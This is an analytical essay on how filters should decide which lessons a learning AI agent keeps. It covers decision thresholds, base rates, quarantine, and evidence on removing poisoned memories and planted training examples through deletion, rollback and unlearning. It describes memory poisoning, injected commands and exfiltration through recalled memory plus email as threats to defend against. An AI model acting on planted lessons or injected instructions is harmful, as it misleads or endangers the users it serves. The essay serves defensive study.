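
Suppose an item is bad with probability p. Let C_a be the cost of admitting a bad item and C_r the cost of rejecting a good one. The expected cost is p · C_a if the filter admits the item and (1 − p) · C_r if it rejects it. Rejecting is cheaper when p · C_a > (1 − p) · C_r, which rearranges to

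p > C_r / (C_r + C_a)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two options. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a bad note does four times as much harm as losing a good one, the filter should reject any note with more than a 20% chance of being bad. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

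A developer who can't put numbers on these harms can work backwards from the threshold she would choose, as doctors do. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The developer could likewise ask herself how high the chance of a note being false would have to be before she would rather lose it.

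The threshold can differ from item to item. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if the probability is above about 2%. Similarly, a coding agent could learn a formatting preference on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence to learn a settings address.

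### What it takes to undo a lesson

A rough estimate of the cost of a bad lesson is

C_a = n · h · t + R

where n is the number of people who use the agent, h is the daily harm to each of them, t is the number of days before somebody removes the lesson, and R covers the removal and whatever harm remains afterwards.

If a good lesson would help every user and a bad one would hurt every user, n cancels out of the ratio, so a large n does not call for a stricter filter. But many good lessons are local. The developer's remark about the template helps one project, while a false settings address in a shared model could mislead everyone who uses the library.

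The other terms depend on where the lesson is stored.

| Where the lesson is | How to undo it | What may remain | What else the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Delete the record | Summaries and notes that drew on it | Little, if the deletion is precise |
| Temporary weights | Reset them | Notes and actions from before the reset | What it learned since the last reset |
| Weights with saved earlier versions | Return to an earlier version | Bad examples in the logs | Every lesson since that version |
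| Weights that the developer wants to keep | Unlearning | Often part of the behaviour | Sometimes general ability |

Memory is the easiest to repair, but deleting one record may not be enough. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent invented secrets, let its software summarize them, and then deleted the original record. When asked once, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still revealed the secret in about two thirds of cases, but it never did so when the secret had not been in its memory. In another test, three small models reconstructed each secret in 62% to 99% of cases when only its separate parts and a rule for combining them remained. Removing or rebuilding every record derived from the original reduced recovery to zero, but this requires a complete lineage showing which records those are.

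Agents often damage good memories when they clean up bad ones. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The agents removed the planted memory in 86% of poisoned cases, but did so while keeping all the required good memories in only 56% of cases. This rate ranged from 21% to 93% between combinations. *memorywire* (2026) reports that every automatic repair failed when it tried to remove a bad instruction from an otherwise true note and keep the rest, so its system holds such notes for a person to review.

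Restoring a version of the model from before it learned a bad lesson reliably removes that lesson. But if Cursor discovered the lesson ten days after the model learned it, it would have to give up nearly 50 updates, at one update every five hours. It could then retrain on the good sessions, if it knew which ones they were. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that retraining fails when developers have found only some of the planted examples, because the rest teach the lesson again.

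Unlearning tries to remove one lesson from the weights and keep everything else. A common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the bad examples:

θ′ = θ + α ∇L(bad examples; θ)

Unlearning makes the model worse at predicting the examples it is meant to forget. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied it to a model that summarises text. Unlearning about 1,000 planted examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and the software restored the previous version if quality fell below 95% of the original score. That is quick, but unlearning may not work. *Position* (2026) cites experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove what planted examples had taught, even though the researchers had identified those examples.

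Some lessons that a model seems to have forgotten in tests return when the model is compressed. Companies often compress models to four bits per weight to make them cheaper to run. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) calculates that unlearning may change each weight by about a millionth, while the rounding step in four-bit compression is more than 800 times as large, so rounding cancels most of the change. It also cites 2025 experiments in which compression restored up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods and found none that combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) resists compression better, but one score for knowledge of news articles the model was supposed to forget still rose from about 19 to 29 after compression.

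Further training can also restore a lesson that was removed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining restored 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material for two unlearning methods. Models that seemed to resist retraining had often lost their general abilities as well. The retraining was a deliberate attack, but *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which small amounts of loosely related, harmless data had the same effect. An agent that keeps learning receives such data every day, which is a good reason to use a threshold nearer 1% for shared weights even if 20% is acceptable for a note that one user can delete.

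### When bad items are rare

Suppose attackers planted one in every 10,000 items. A filter that catches 68% of planted items and stops 1% of good ones, roughly what Dash and colleagues measured for PromptArmor, would sort a million items like this:

| | Planted | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Filter raises an alarm | 68 | 9,999 |
| Filter lets it through | 32 | 989,901 |

Only 68 of the 10,067 alarms are real, or 0.68%. In general, with a share π of bad items, a detection rate D and a false alarm rate A, the share of real alarms is

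πD / (πD + (1 − π)A)

Under the threshold rule, this filter should not reject the items it flags, even if learning a bad lesson is 100 times as harmful as losing a good one. A flagged item has a 0.68% chance of being bad, which is below the 1% threshold for that ratio. Rejecting flagged items makes sense only if a bad lesson does at least 147 times as much harm.

Catching every planted item would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 15,000. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that false alarms are the limiting factor in such a system's performance.

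Published tests can understate the share of alarms that are false because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12 false alarms for every correct one when 2% of sessions contained an attack.

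A classifier's score can mislead for the same reason. If the classifier learned from data with a share b of bad items and now works where the share is b′, Elkan's correction, written in odds, is

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) · [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

If a classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad items gives an item a 99% probability of being bad, the corrected probability is about 1% when one item in 10,000 is bad in deployment. This correction assumes that good and bad items each look the same in deployment as in training, and an attacker can make that assumption false by writing something new.

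The same alarm can be more informative when the filter also takes into account where the text came from. If one in 100 anonymous web comments were planted, a flagged comment would have a 41% chance of being planted. A filter could therefore reject flagged anonymous comments and still admit flagged remarks typed by the developer.

### Review and quarantine

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that inspecting one automatic warning about a software bug typically takes 10 to 20 minutes. If a suspicious lesson took as long, people would need between 1,700 and 3,400 hours to review all 10,067 flagged items and find the 68 planted ones. With about 147 harmless items for each planted one, reviewers might well start approving items without reading them closely.

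A language model could sort the alarms first, but it might discard some of the real ones. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90% of the false alarms from a security system, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it a real attack. At those rates, the example would be left with about 1,000 false alarms and only 32 to 44 of the 100 planted items.

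Whether quarantine is worthwhile depends on its own cost, C_q, which includes the reviewer's time and the delay. If the reviewer always decides correctly, quarantine is cheaper than both admitting and rejecting when

C_q/C_a < p < 1 − C_q/C_r

Suppose C_q is half of C_r. If a bad lesson does 100 times as much harm as losing a good one, quarantine is best for any p between 0.5% and 50%, which includes the flagged items in the example. If it does only four times as much harm, the range starts at 12.5%, which is above p for the flagged items, so the filter should admit them. If C_q is greater than C_r, rejecting is always better than quarantine. A 15-minute review is therefore not worthwhile for a note that would save somebody five minutes, but it may be for a lesson that would help thousands of users.

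Quarantine takes less work without a reviewer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. An agent's software could hold the settings address until independent sources support it, as SAGE-Mem does with new claims. If a second filter with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, also flagged the address, the chance that the address was bad would rise from 0.68% to about 32%. Two classifiers that read the same text will probably share many mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence. Waiting works only for lessons the agent can do without for a while, which rules out most test-time training.

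### The Price of Safety

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik measured how much memory filters hurt an agent's performance when nobody is attacking. The study used five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public memory benchmark, each cut to 150 turns. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stored memories from these 750 turns and then answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran every condition three times on each conversation.

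Sanitisation searches each turn for eight patterns typical of injected commands. The provenance check blocks turns that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection uses the agent's own model to check whether a turn looks suspicious. The reranker uses the same model to check whether each of the ten memories retrieved for a question is trustworthy.

| Defence | False alarms | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
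|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0% | 0% | +0.7 | Includes zero |
| Provenance check | 0% | 0% | +0.8 | Includes zero |
| Anomaly detection | 0.4% | 1.5% | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 |
| Reranker | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of retrieved memories | 4.5% | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 |

LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's and the provenance check had nothing to block. Its perfect record is therefore not evidence of how well provenance filters work. With a real agent, the same rule would reject every web page and tool result.

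The gain from anomaly detection probably isn't real either. Blocking one turn changes which memories the agent extracts from later turns, which can shift the results by chance. Accuracy on one conversation was nine points higher with the provenance check than without it, even though the check blocked nothing.

An outside annotator examined 50 memories that the reranker had dropped, and Bhowmik decided the four unclear cases. Only two of the memories contained anything that justified dropping them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases a right answer became wrong. Overall, the reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. It judged each memory without the question or the original turn, and it could reject the same memory every time the agent retrieved it.

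These losses had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the interval for the reranker includes a drop of 2.6 points, or 26 more wrong answers in every 1,000. The agent could also often answer from other memories it had retrieved, but that would not help with the remark about the template if the agent had stored it only once. Filters can do much more harm in other settings. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo in which an injection detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's task completion rate from 69.0% to 41.5% when there was no attack.

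### Who loses the most lessons

An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose that 98% of users do ordinary work and lose 0.5% of their good lessons, while the other 2% do unusual work and lose 25.5%. If every user provides the same number of good lessons, the average loss is 1%, as in the earlier example. Most users would hardly notice the filter, but a few would have an agent that fails to learn about a quarter of the good lessons they give it.

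Abbasi and colleagues found a difference of this kind in synthetic agent sessions. Their detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a more extreme case. In 4,360 harmless sessions, its detector in effect flagged agents for recalling something from memory and then sending an email. An attacker stealing data through memory has to take both steps, but so does an assistant that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team.

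Such mistakes would most affect people like security researchers, whose ordinary work involves attack code, and developers who use unusual tools. The agent also has the most to learn from these users, because few others can teach it the same things. If the filter rejects a lesson about a rarely used library, the agent may never see that lesson again, whereas one about a popular library will probably come up again soon. C_r is therefore higher for the rare lesson, so the threshold rule calls for a more lenient filter. However, rare lessons are also the hardest to confirm from a second source.

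Developers can at least measure false alarms separately for different kinds of work, using lessons that people have checked. They can also save a doubtful lesson in the agent's memory for that user and keep it out of the shared model. The agent would then still learn from an honest specialist, and a wrong lesson would affect only her own work until she deleted it.
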